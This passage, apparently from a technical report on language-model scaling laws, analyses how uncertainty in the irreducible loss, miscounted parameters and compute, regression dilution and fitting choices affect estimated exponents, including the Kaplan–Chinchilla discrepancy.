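The same equation shows how much of the uncertainty in γ comes from E. If the loss and slope in the middle of the range are held fixed, changing the replication's E by one standard error, 0.03, in either direction gives a γ of 0.171 or 0.186. Halving the reducible loss takes 58 times as much compute at the lower value and 41 times as much at the higher. To improve on the Chinchilla experiments, an outside check would have to determine E to better than about 0.03, or γ to better than about 0.008.

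Leaving E out altogether is the extreme case. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares fits with and without E for six Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Without E, the size exponent was roughly half as large and the average squared error was almost ten times as high.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much E varies by chance. They fitted the formula to several independent samples, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fits agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely, and E makes up nearly all of the predicted loss far enough beyond the data. The treatment of E can therefore change which model design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network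 in a stable range. The design that did worse in the experiments was predicted to do better eventually when each design had its own E, but not when the two shared one.

An error in γ also matters more the further a forecast extends. If γ is off by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss is off by about 2% after a tenfold increase in compute and 6% after a 300-fold increase. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also describes the error as growing with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, and notes that estimating E adds uncertainty tied to the exponent. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar pattern in the recovered Chinchilla runs. The standard formula fit the full dataset well, but when the largest runs were left out of the fit, its predictions for them got worse as the gap in compute widened.

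All of this assumes that the formula is right. Videau and colleagues, who add a coupling exponent to it, warn that α and β from one version cannot be used in the other. On their data, the gap between the two versions' estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter grows to a factor of 100 at the budgets of the largest current models. Anyone running an outside check therefore has to state which formula the exponent comes from.

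### Formulas that fit almost equally well

Standard errors describe the spread around one best fit, so they can miss a quite different set of constants that fits almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched systematically for such alternatives using a method called branch and bound.

The usual downhill search returns a set of constants but gives no indication of how much better another set might be. Branch and bound divides the space of possible constants into boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit for every constant, and rules out whole boxes at once. For this it needs a quick way to tell how well any formula in a box could possibly fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei obtain one by rewriting the size term:

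A/N^α = P r^s, where P = A/N₀^α, r = e^(−α) and s = ln(N/N₀)

Here N₀ is the smallest model in the series, and s is now a model's distance from N₀ on a logarithmic scale. The same change applies to the data term. Since s is never negative for the models in the series, raising E, P or r never lowers the predicted loss. Every prediction from a box therefore lies between the predictions at its lowest and highest corners. If a model's measured loss lies outside that interval, every formula in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Combining these minimum errors gives a lower limit on the misfit for the whole box.

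The algorithm repeatedly takes the box with the lowest limit and cuts it in half along its widest side. It discards any box whose limit is higher than the misfit of the best formula found so far. Once that misfit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining limit, no other formula in the search range can beat the best one by more than the tolerance. A variant of the algorithm finds the highest and lowest losses that near-optimal formulas predict for a larger model.

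Mlodozeniec and Frei first applied this to artificial data. They generated ten losses at budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP and added 2% random noise. Two formulas each fitted these points with a misfit within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest budget, they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Among all the formulas that fitted this well, the predicted loss at that budget ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

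This example proves only that the problem can occur. Mlodozeniec and Frei chose the true curve, a power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along, so that several formulas would fit. Ten points with 2% noise are also much weaker evidence than the Chinchilla runs.

The four real series are more relevant to actual forecasts. They contain between 81 and 149 runs each and include the Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran the standard search on each series from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for formulas that fit at least as well as the search's result but predicted the highest and lowest losses for a much larger model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The estimates of the compute needed from these formulas differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the series.

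These factors combine two sources of error. The standard search did not find the best fit in any of the four series, and its misfit was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Some of the alternatives therefore fitted better than the standard result, and a more thorough search would have excluded others. More starting points generally narrowed the range, although for Llama 3 a search from only 32 points found a better fit than the one from 3,125. The true range could also be wider than reported, because Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extremes with a local search that could have missed wider ones. They did not have the computing budget to find a guaranteed range for the full five-constant formula at a usefully tight tolerance.

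The factors are not confidence intervals either, because a formula whose misfit is 1% above the minimum has no fixed probability of being right. The analysis also treats each measured loss as exact, although repeating a run with a different random seed would give a slightly different loss. The factors are best read as showing that a routine fit, reported as a single set of exponents, can leave a forecast uncertain by a factor of ten or more in compute at 300 times the scale of the experiments. The factor of 21 between the two Chinchilla fits is similar in size.

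### What scaling-law papers report

Researchers could examine the Chinchilla exponents this closely only because the figure contained the data. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most omit details needed to repeat their analyses.

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
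| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| The measured scores or the trained models | 17 |

Fifteen of the surveyed papers did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. The reported number of data points per fit ranged from four to several hundred and was usually below 50. Only 13 papers included models with more than 2 billion parameters. Most papers did not test their law in any meaningful way, for instance by predicting the loss of a larger model.

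Li and colleagues then refitted three sets of runs, changing one choice at a time, and found that the missing details matter. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that started from the published constants ended almost exactly where it began and so appeared to confirm them, even though searching from the full grid of starting points led to a better fit. In their own models, using one learning rate for every size instead of tuning it for each gave very different laws. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the best value depends on model size.

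Lourie and colleagues found that tuning had an even larger effect on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 16 combinations of training settings per model size, the results were too noisy to estimate a scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. If small models are further from their best possible loss than larger ones, the curve looks steeper than it is.

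Outsiders can repeat the fit for the 17 papers that provide scores or models and estimate how uncertain the exponents are. For most of the others, readers cannot tell whether the uncertainty is closer to the interval of 0.001 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported or the interval of 0.05 that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the same experiments.

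## How the way of counting compute changes the exponents

Li and colleagues found gaps in how papers describe their counting of parameters and compute. Miscounting by the same factor for every model has little effect on the exponents, but an error that varies with scale changes them. This kind of error explains much of the best-known disagreement about scaling laws, which is between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues over how fast model size should grow with compute.

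### Constant errors and counting drift

Suppose an analyst records compute as R = mC, where C is the true figure and m is the same for every run. Replacing C with R/m in the compute law gives

L = E + K m^γ R^(−γ)

If every compute figure is off by the same factor, the exponent is still γ, and only the constant multiplying the power of compute changes. On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, the curve moves sideways and keeps its shape. If γ is 0.178, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, whether the analyst's figures are all correct or all half the true value. The allocation exponent stays the same for the same reason.

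Now suppose the error grows or shrinks steadily with scale, so that R = mC^(1+κ). The number κ is the counting drift. It is positive if the record misses a larger share of the operations in small runs, and negative if it misses a larger share in large ones. Solving for C gives C = (R/m)^(1/(1+κ)), and substituting this into the compute law and the rule for the best model size gives

L = E + K′ R^(−γ/(1+κ)) and N = G′ R^(a/(1+κ))

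where K′ and G′ gather the constants. Both fitted exponents equal the true ones divided by 1 + κ. This assumes that the analyst counts N correctly and that the error depends only on total compute, so that it does not affect which model looks best at a given budget.

For example, take a count that misses half the operations at 10^18 FLOP and almost none at 10^22. True compute grows by a factor of 10,000 over this range and recorded compute by 20,000, so

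1 + κ = log(20,000) / log(10,000) = 1.075

A true γ of 0.178 then appears as 0.166, and a true allocation exponent of 0.50 appears as 0.465. The analyst would conclude that halving the reducible loss takes 66 times the compute, when it takes 49 times. The drift ends at 10^22 FLOP, because by then the count misses almost no compute. Extending the fitted curve to 10^26 FLOP would therefore overestimate the reducible loss by about 12%. Hardware counts that assume constant utilization can drift the other way because utilization has risen over the years, which makes γ look too high.

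### Miscounting model size as well

An operation count contains N, so an analyst who leaves out some of the parameters usually gets both N and C wrong. Let the recorded model size M be proportional to N^p, with p above one if the count misses a larger share of small models. N^(−α) is then proportional to M^(−α/p), and the standard formula keeps its form with α/p in place of α. If the analyst records compute as 6MD, the fitted exponents become

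a′ = β/(α/p + β) and γ′ = αβ/(α + pβ)

With α = β = 0.35 and p = 3, the allocation exponent rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and the compute exponent falls from 0.175 to 0.088. Drift in compute alone would have lowered both, but here the allocation exponent rises because recorded model size is exaggerated more than recorded compute. The compute exponent still equals γ/(1+κ), with κ = a(p − 1).

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by deliberately miscounting the parameters of the Chinchilla models and refitting the formula. Multiplying every count by the same number left α almost unchanged. When they stretched or compressed the range of sizes using a power law with exponent p between about 0.3 and 3, the fitted α followed 0.35/p almost exactly. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, changes a small model's count by a larger proportion than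 a large model's. When they did this to every model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and the irreducible loss from 1.57 to 1.90.

### Two exponents from Kaplan and colleagues

Kaplan and colleagues published two allocation exponents, 0.88 and 0.73. If compute grows a hundredfold, the best model becomes 57 times as large with an exponent of 0.88 and 29 times as large with 0.73. With the exponent of about 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, it becomes about 10 times as large.

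The figure of 0.88 relates model size to the compute that the runs actually used, at a fixed batch size of 2^19 tokens, or about 524,000, per training step. The better-known figure of 0.73 relates it to an adjusted quantity, C_min. This is the compute that Kaplan and colleagues estimated a run would have needed with a much smaller batch. Very large batches waste compute, because past a certain size extra tokens add little to the quality of each step. That size, the critical batch size, rises as the loss falls:

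C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit), with B_crit ≈ 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8

The adjustment reduces the compute of a run that ends at a loss of 6 to about one fourteenth of its raw value, and that of a run that ends at 3 to about two thirds. Small runs end at higher losses, so they lose a larger share of their compute. In effect, the adjustment deliberately introduces a positive counting drift, and both exponents fall as the formula predicts. The allocation exponent falls by a factor of 1.21, and the loss exponent falls by a factor of 1.14, from 0.057 to 0.050. The factors differ somewhat because the adjustment depends on each run's loss and is not an exact power law.

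Authors do not always specify which exponent they mean. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives 0.73 when describing the findings of Kaplan and colleagues, but 0.88 as the starting point when summarizing the later corrections.

### Retracing the disagreement by experiment

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, started from the raw exponent of 0.88. They analysed more than 900 training runs, covering 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and budgets from about 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Using two collections of web text, they first imitated Kaplan and colleagues' setup, then changed one part at a time.

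| Setup | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| With output-layer operations | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| With shorter warmup as well | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| With learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| With optimizer tuning by model size, and no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

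The output layer turns the network's final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its parameter count is the vocabulary size times the network's width, while the count for the other layers grows roughly with the cube of the width. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both N and C. In the models that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving it out reduces the parameter count of the smallest from 5.2 million to 0.33 million and that of the largest by only 8%.

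Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, this was at least as long as the best training run. Small models needed extra data to get through warmup, so the best model size looked too low there and seemed to grow too steeply with compute. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

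The last correction concerned the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. With 524,000 tokens per step, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues searched for good settings on models of up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated them to larger sizes. The batch size rose from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, and the learning rate fell by a factor of about five. They also adjusted β2, which controls how long the optimizer averages the squares of past gradients. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the resulting law predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

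Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested a different cause, a mismatch between each run's length and its learning-rate decay schedule. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the mismatch moved the exponent by only about 0.03. They reached an exponent of 0.50 with a constant learning rate after warmup, so their final result does not depend on decay.

Only the output-layer correction changes how compute is counted. On RefinedWeb, it accounts for 0.13 of the total fall of 0.34 in the exponent, although the size of each step may depend on the order of the corrections. The warmup and optimizer changes improve the small models themselves. Omitting the output layer's operations made the smallest model's compute count about 16 times too low, and a complete hardware record might have exposed that error. It could not have shown that the warmup was too long, because the chips would have performed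 the same number of operations with a shorter one.

The errors also partly cancelled in the loss curve. Poor training settings made the losses of small models too high, and leaving out some operations made their compute count too low. When Porian and colleagues plotted the best loss against compute, the curves from the original and fully corrected setups nearly coincided. Someone who saw only the loss curve could have missed that the allocation exponent was too high by about 0.33.

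Porian and colleagues also examined an error that is close to constant. The 6ND rule omits the compute used to compare tokens, which would add between 10% and 21% to the effective size of their models. This share rises and then falls across the range of models, so including it barely changed the exponents. It still raised the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's compute budget by about 16 billion parameters, because the fits were extrapolated more than four orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

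### Embedding parameters at small scale

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) worked from the adjusted exponent of 0.73 and attributed most of the gap to counting alone. They assumed the Chinchilla formula, which uses total parameters, was true and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have found.

The parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out belong to the embeddings, the tables that represent each token as a list of numbers. If M is the number of parameters without embeddings, the total is approximately

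N = M + ωM^(1/3)

The cube root appears because embeddings grow with the width of the network, while the other parameters grow with its cube when depth and width increase together. Fitting the sizes of the Chinchilla models gave ω = 47,491. For very small models the second term dominates, so M grows as the cube of N. This is the p = 3 case above, which gives an allocation exponent of β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76 with the constants from the replication by Besiroglu and colleagues.

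The value of p falls from three for very small models to one for very large ones, and the exponent is not constant. Pearce and Song derived the exponent's local value, the slope at a particular model size. With the replication's constants, their expression gives the following values.

| Parameters without embeddings | Share of total left out | Local allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
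| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

The exponent rises well above 0.76 in the middle of the range because the miscount also changes which model looks best. When embeddings dominate, doubling M doubles the recorded compute per token but raises the total number of parameters by only about a quarter. Larger models therefore seem to use too much compute for what they gain, and the apparent optimum is a model that is too small, trained on too much data. As the embeddings' share shrinks, this bias disappears and the apparent optimal model size rises quickly toward the true one.

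Pearce and Song then simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, about the range that Kaplan and colleagues used. A single power law fitted to the results had an exponent of 0.78 with the replication's constants and 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants. The same simulation explained most of the difference in the loss exponents. Fitting a law with no irreducible term gave 0.069 or 0.066, fairly close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues found for raw compute and far below the Chinchilla value of 0.178.

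As a check, Pearce and Song trained five models with between 0.8 million and 4.6 million total parameters. The allocation exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had much less effect, and the exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 as long as they chose the best learning rate for each model. When they used one learning rate for all sizes, the exponent was 0.58.

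### Where the two accounts differ

Pearce and Song correct N in nearly the same way as Porian and colleagues. Both studies add vocabulary size times width, the number of entries in a matrix that Kaplan and colleagues apparently used both to represent incoming tokens and to score the next one. Pearce and Song call these entries embedding parameters, while Porian and colleagues call the matrix the output layer. Both studies also find that the learning rate needs tuning but does not need to decay.

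Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about whether the incomplete compute count is enough to explain the higher exponent. In Pearce and Song's simulation, the incomplete count alone raises the exponent to 0.73 or slightly above, which leaves none of the increase to attribute to warmup. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted exponent, obtaining 0.717, but they restored the long warmup and the incomplete count together, so their result does not show how much each contributed.

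Porian and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence about what happened in the original study. They used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's experiments, roughly matching Kaplan and colleagues, and measured the effect of a long warmup directly. Pearce and Song's simulation assumes that the Chinchilla formula holds for models with a few hundred non-embedding parameters, although the smallest Chinchilla model had 44 million parameters in total. Their derivation is more useful for explaining why the counting error has such a large effect and why it fades at larger scales.

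Fits can still depend on scale when compute is counted correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues included embeddings in both parameters and operations and still found that the best loss did not follow a straight line against compute on logarithmic axes. Fits to the smallest runs gave different predictions from fits to the largest, and the curvature suggested that the best models at large compute budgets might be smaller than their law implied.

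### Later experiments

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) provides further evidence that the way of counting matters, though its experiments used transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. When embeddings were included, model size and data grew at almost the same rate. When they were excluded, the allocation exponent was 0.74. This difference appeared without a change in the learning-rate schedule, although the paper suggests that schedules may matter more in deeper networks. The match with Kaplan and colleagues is less close than it appears, because the exponents for model size and data sum to 1.13, whereas they would sum to one if the 6ND rule were applied consistently.

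Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, studied networks whose units send all-or-nothing signals. They trained 19 models at four budgets between 3 × 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and analysed the same runs in three ways.

| Parameters included in N | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|
| Neither input embeddings nor output layer | 0.75 |
| Output layer only | 0.62 |
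| Both | 0.56 |

The budgets are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from N. A power law fitted the four points about equally well each time, so the quality of the fit cannot reveal a miscount. Saunders and colleagues prefer the total count, as Pearce and Song recommend, and conclude that most of the apparent departure from 0.50 is an artifact of counting. The exponent is uncertain anyway with so few budgets. Leaving out one budget at a time gave total-count exponents between 0.53 and 0.62.

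When a model has separate input and output matrices, the parameter count that includes the output matrix but leaves out the input matrix tracks the number of operations more closely than the total count does, because looking up an input embedding takes almost no arithmetic. That count gives an exponent of 0.62 here. An analyst who compares a hardware record with 6ND should therefore use a different N from the one that Saunders and colleagues used for their main result.

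The three power laws cannot all continue to larger models, because the three counts must converge as embeddings become a negligible share of the total. If the fitted trends continued, the strictest count, which excludes embeddings, would exceed the total at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, only twice the largest budget in the fits.

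## How much error in compute a check can tolerate

Counting drift biases estimates of γ in one direction. Reported compute figures also contain random errors, such as a wrong guess about one developer's utilization, which can make an estimate too high or too low. The compute law, L = E + K C^(−γ), determines how large these errors can be before a check stops being useful. The tolerances below are original calculations from that law, not published results.

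### Two models

Take two models trained with one recipe and a near-optimal split between parameters and data. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute and l its reducible loss, L − E. The compute law then gives

γ = log10(l₁/l₂) / (x₂ − x₁)

The losses supply the numerator and the compute records supply the denominator. Let R be the true value of x₂ − x₁, which is the number of orders of magnitude between the two models. Suppose that each recorded x has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The recorded difference then has a standard deviation of √2·σ, and if this is small compared with R,

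relative error of γ ≈ √2 σ / R

Epoch AI's confidence labels for its compute figures can be converted into σ. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way means σ = log10(3)/1.645 = 0.29.

| Label | σ | Error in γ, models 2 orders of magnitude apart | Error in γ, models 5 orders of magnitude apart |
|---|---|---|---|
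| Confident | 0.29 | 21% | 8% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 43% | 17% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 64% | 26% |

The approximation is poor for the Speculative figures. If two models differ in training compute by two orders of magnitude, there is a 6% chance that their Speculative figures are in the wrong order, which would make γ negative.

The two rival values of γ from the Chinchilla runs, 0.154 and 0.178, differ by about 15%. To separate them by two standard errors, a check needs a standard error of at most 7.5%. For models two orders of magnitude apart, σ can then be at most 0.106, which is a factor of about 1.3 in compute. The corresponding 90% interval is a factor of 1.5 either way, much narrower than the factor of 3 for a Confident figure. Two Confident models would have to be 5.5 orders of magnitude apart to reach the same standard error. The hardware and operation counts that Erben and colleagues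 compared differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If that average were the standard deviation, the error over two orders of magnitude would be about 10%.

### More models

With more than two models, an analyst can fit a straight line to log10 l against x. Lourie and colleagues set out the standard result that the slope of a least-squares line is a weighted sum of the measurements. The weight of model j is (xⱼ − x̄)/(n s²), where n is the number of models, x̄ is their mean x and s is the standard deviation of x among them. Lourie and colleagues use this result for errors in the loss, but it works for compute as well, because overstating x by e has the same effect on the line as raising log10 l by γe. Squaring the contributions of all the models and adding them up gives

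relative error of γ ≈ σ / (√n · s)

For two models, s is R/2 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For ten models spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, s is about 1.6, and the error in γ is 6% with Confident figures, 12% with Likely ones and 18% with Speculative ones. At 6%, the rival values would be more than two standard errors apart, so in principle a check can succeed even if each compute figure is uncertain by a factor of three.

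The range of the models matters more than their number. Doubling the range halves the error, while doubling the number of models cuts it by only about 30%. Lourie and colleagues likewise expect a few well-separated scales to be far more informative than many close together. The smallest and largest models also have the most influence on the slope. In the ten-model example, overstating the compute of the largest model by a factor of three lowers γ by about 5%, while the same mistake for a model near the middle changes it by only 0.5%. Putting five models at each end of the range would reduce the error from 6% to under 4%, but would leave none in between to show whether the line is straight.

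### Mixed recipes, shared errors and noisy losses

These calculations assume that all the models use the same training recipe, that their compute errors are independent, that E is known and that the measured losses are exact. Published models rarely meet all four conditions.

A better training recipe reaches the same loss with less compute, so a difference between recipes distorts a fitted exponent in the same way as an error in the compute figures. For example, Brehmer and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer to predict how rigid objects move and collide, a standard one and one with the symmetries of three-dimensional space built in. Their compute exponents were similar, 0.268 and 0.236, but the symmetric model had about half the loss at any given compute budget. According to their fitted laws, an analyst who compared a standard model trained with 10^17 FLOP with a symmetric one trained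 with 10^19 would get an exponent of 0.40. Swapping the two models' compute budgets would give 0.11.

Random differences between training recipes have a milder effect. If their standard deviation were equivalent to a factor of two in compute, the error for ten Confident models would rise from 6% to 8%. In practice, newer models are usually both larger and better designed, so algorithmic progress tends to make the estimate of γ too high.

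Models often share compute errors as well. When a developer does not report utilization, Epoch AI estimates it from comparable models of a similar period, so one wrong assumption can affect a whole generation of models. Unlike an error common to every model, an error common to one generation changes γ. Suppose the five smaller models in the ten-model example belong to one generation and the five larger ones to the next, and each generation has one shared error with a σ of 0.29. The error in γ is then 11% instead of 6%, and adding more models from the same two generations would barely reduce it. Counting drift does not average out. A drift that reaches a factor of six over five orders of magnitude would by itself turn a γ of 0.178 into 0.154.

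Errors in the loss matter most for the largest models, which have the least reducible loss left. An error of δ in the loss is equivalent to an error of δ/(2.3γl) in x. With the constants Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla runs, an error of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to misstating compute by a factor of 1.08 at 10^20 FLOP, 1.5 at 10^24 and 2.4 at 10^26.

Some of this error comes from random variation between training runs. Averaging several runs would reduce it, but Mlodozeniec and Frei warn that averages may not follow the same scaling law as single runs.

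Imperfect tuning also raises the measured loss. Lourie and colleagues calculate that, when a researcher tries M random combinations of training settings, the expected gap between the best result and the best possible one shrinks as M^(−2/h), where h is the effective number of settings that matter. If h is four, cutting the gap to a quarter takes 16 times as many runs. They found that h falls toward one as models grow, and when h is one, doubling the runs is enough. The formula leaves out the randomness of training itself.

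### Unknown irreducible loss

The assumption that E is known causes the most error, because most of a large model's loss is irreducible. Two models trained with 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have losses of 2.141 and 1.960 if they followed the law of Besiroglu and colleagues exactly. With the correct E of 1.817 and perfect compute records, these losses give a γ of 0.178. Raising E by one standard error, 0.03, gives 0.209, and lowering it by the same amount gives 0.156. With the E that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 1.69, γ is 0.11, well below either of the rival values.

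Taking E from a small experiment also makes the check less independent, since the same fit produced the exponent being checked. The alternative is to estimate E and γ together from the large models. For three models spaced R orders of magnitude apart, E cancels out:

γ = log10[(L₁ − L₂)/(L₂ − L₃)] / R

The formula uses only differences between losses, which are much more sensitive to errors in compute than the ratio l₁/l₂ is. If the three models span five orders of magnitude and γ is 0.178, the relative error in γ is 1.07σ, compared with 0.28σ when E is known. The increase is almost as large with ten models. If their compute figures are Confident and spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, having to estimate E raises the error in γ from 6% to 21%, which is no better than using two such models two orders of magnitude apart with E known. Reducing the error to 7.5% would take about 110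 Confident models, or ten models whose compute figures have a standard deviation of a factor of 1.3.

Fits to actual training runs confirm that E is hard to determine. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it the most challenging constant to identify, because this requires runs in which the model, the dataset and the training length are all large. The paper fitted a formula with eight constants to nine sets of runs. On the Chinchilla data, the 95% interval for E was 0.42 to 1.88. The interval is wide partly because of the extra constants, since the standard formula gives a standard error of only 0.03 on nearly the same runs.

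Changing the irreducible loss E can also change the exponent considerably. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the compute exponent for one set of runs was 0.044 without an irreducible loss and 0.065 with a fitted one of about 0.99. A curve with two exponents gave about 0.115 at small scales and 0.032 at large ones. If loss behaves like this, a check on large models would measure a different exponent from small experiments, even with perfect data.

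A close fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular γ. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixed the exponent at one sixth for theoretical reasons and fitted only E and K to 18 compute-optimal points. The fit accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, with an E of 1.52. This result agrees with the theory, but a somewhat different exponent with a different E might fit almost as well over the three orders of magnitude the points cover.

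### Regression dilution

Random errors in compute add uncertainty to the fitted slope and also make it too flat, an effect statisticians call regression dilution. The model with the most recorded compute in a dataset is more likely than the others to have had its compute overestimated, in which case its loss is too high for its recorded compute. The model with the least recorded compute is more likely to have had its compute underestimated, in which case its loss is too low. Both errors flatten the line. Random errors in loss don't, because they move points up and down without stretching the horizontal range.

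For a straight-line fit with E known, and errors independent of true compute, the average size of the effect is

fitted γ ≈ γ × s² / (s² + σ²)

where s is again the standard deviation of true x among the models. More models reduce the random error but not the dilution. The table shows what a true γ of 0.178 would look like with ten evenly spread models.

| Label | Fitted γ, models spread over 5 orders of magnitude | Fitted γ, models spread over 2 orders of magnitude |
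|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.172 | 0.148 |
| Likely | 0.155 | 0.093 |
| Speculative | 0.135 | 0.059 |

Dilution lowers γ by 13% when Likely figures span five orders of magnitude. An analyst who ignored it would conclude that the data supported the published Chinchilla value of 0.154, even though the replication's value was correct. Over two orders of magnitude, even Confident figures would produce a γ below the published value.

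Schaeffer and colleagues found a related effect when they multiplied the parameter counts of the Chinchilla models by random factors and refitted the formula. The size exponent α fell only slightly, and the main effect was greater uncertainty in all five constants. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict when the constant E is fitted, because part of the error can change E instead of the exponent.

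Only some compute errors cause dilution. If developers report chip-hours accurately and an analyst assumes 40% utilization for all of them, the true compute figures scatter around the recorded ones. This is Berkson error, and it leaves the average slope unchanged as long as utilization is unrelated to the recorded size of the run. Errors in secondhand reports of chip numbers or training time are more likely to flatten the slope, because they tend to scatter the recorded figures around the true ones. The table's dilution figures are correct only if all of the error is of this second kind, but Epoch AI's labels combine both.

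### Correcting for dilution

Errors-in-variables regression allows for errors on both axes. Its simplest form multiplies the fitted slope by v/(v − σ²), where v is the variance of recorded x and σ² is the variance of the error in x. If the losses are exact and all models share one recipe, the analyst can instead fit log compute against log reducible loss and take the reciprocal of the slope. This puts the compute errors on the vertical axis, where they cause no bias. When both axes contain errors, Deming regression finds the best line given the ratio of the two error variances.

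The correction needs a value for σ or for this ratio, and neither can be found from the points on the graph. Two independent compute figures for each model would help, because the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their error variances. A wrong correction can be worse than none. For example, if recorded compute is spread evenly over five orders of magnitude and Likely errors are entirely Berkson errors, correcting for dilution would wrongly raise γ by 17%, which is more than the gap between the rival values.

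A Bayesian model can handle these complications together by treating each model's true compute as a latent variable, an unknown quantity to estimate alongside E, K and γ:

recorded x = true x + error shared by the generation + individual error

L = E + K × 10^(−γ × true x) + error in the loss

The analyst gives every unknown a prior, a range of plausible values with probabilities attached. The error on a compute figure can be narrow if the figure comes from a developer's detailed log and wide if it comes from a rumour about chip numbers. A model with two compute figures gets two versions of the first equation. The prior for E can come from training experiments if they measured loss on the same text with the same tokens. The calculation then yields a probability distribution for γ that includes all this uncertainty.

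This method makes the assumptions explicit but cannot replace missing data. If the compute records contain little information, the final distribution for γ will be close to the prior, and an analyst who took that prior from the Chinchilla fits would seem to confirm those fits. Comparing the prior with the final distribution shows how much the records contributed.

### Exact compute gives only γ

If every model were trained with the compute-optimal split between size and data, even perfect records of compute C and loss L would not determine the size and data exponents. Along the optimal path, the loss is E + K C^(−γ), which has only three constants, while the standard formula has five.

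Many formulas produce the same curve. For any α greater than γ, setting β = αγ/(α − γ) gives the right compute exponent, since αβ/(α + β) = γ. Multiplying A and B by the same number leaves the optimal N and D unchanged and multiplies K by that number, so the right multiple also gives the right K. Keeping E the same then reproduces the curve exactly. With γ = 0.178, for example, α and β can both be 0.356, or one can be 0.25 and the other 0.62.

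Brehmer and colleagues trained two transformers whose 95% intervals for the compute exponent overlap almost completely, even though the standard one had α = 0.91 and β = 0.38 and the symmetric one had α = 0.35 and β = 0.73. The best way to spend a larger budget differed greatly between them, with allocation exponents of 0.29 for the standard transformer and 0.68 for the symmetric one. The coupling exponent k of Videau and colleagues also can't be recovered from the losses of optimal models, because those losses determine only the product kαβ/(α + β).

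The allocation exponent a determines how fast the best N grows with C, and α = γ/a and β = γ/(1 − a). Reported values of N, D and C therefore give α and β only if developers chose the best N and D for their compute. A developer that trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter will produce an apparent a of 0.5 whatever the true exponents are. To find out whether that ratio was optimal, someone has to train models with a different one.

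The split of compute between model size and training data has to be far from optimal to raise the reducible loss much. At fixed compute, a model f times the optimal size has (βf^(−α) + αf^β)/(α + β) times the minimum reducible loss. The table gives the excess over that minimum for three pairs of exponents, all with γ = 0.178.

| Exponents | Half the optimal size | Twice the optimal size | A tenth of the optimal size | Ten times the optimal size |
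|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25, β = 0.62 | 3% | 4% | 34% | 60% |
| α = 0.356, β = 0.356 | 3% | 3% | 36% | 36% |
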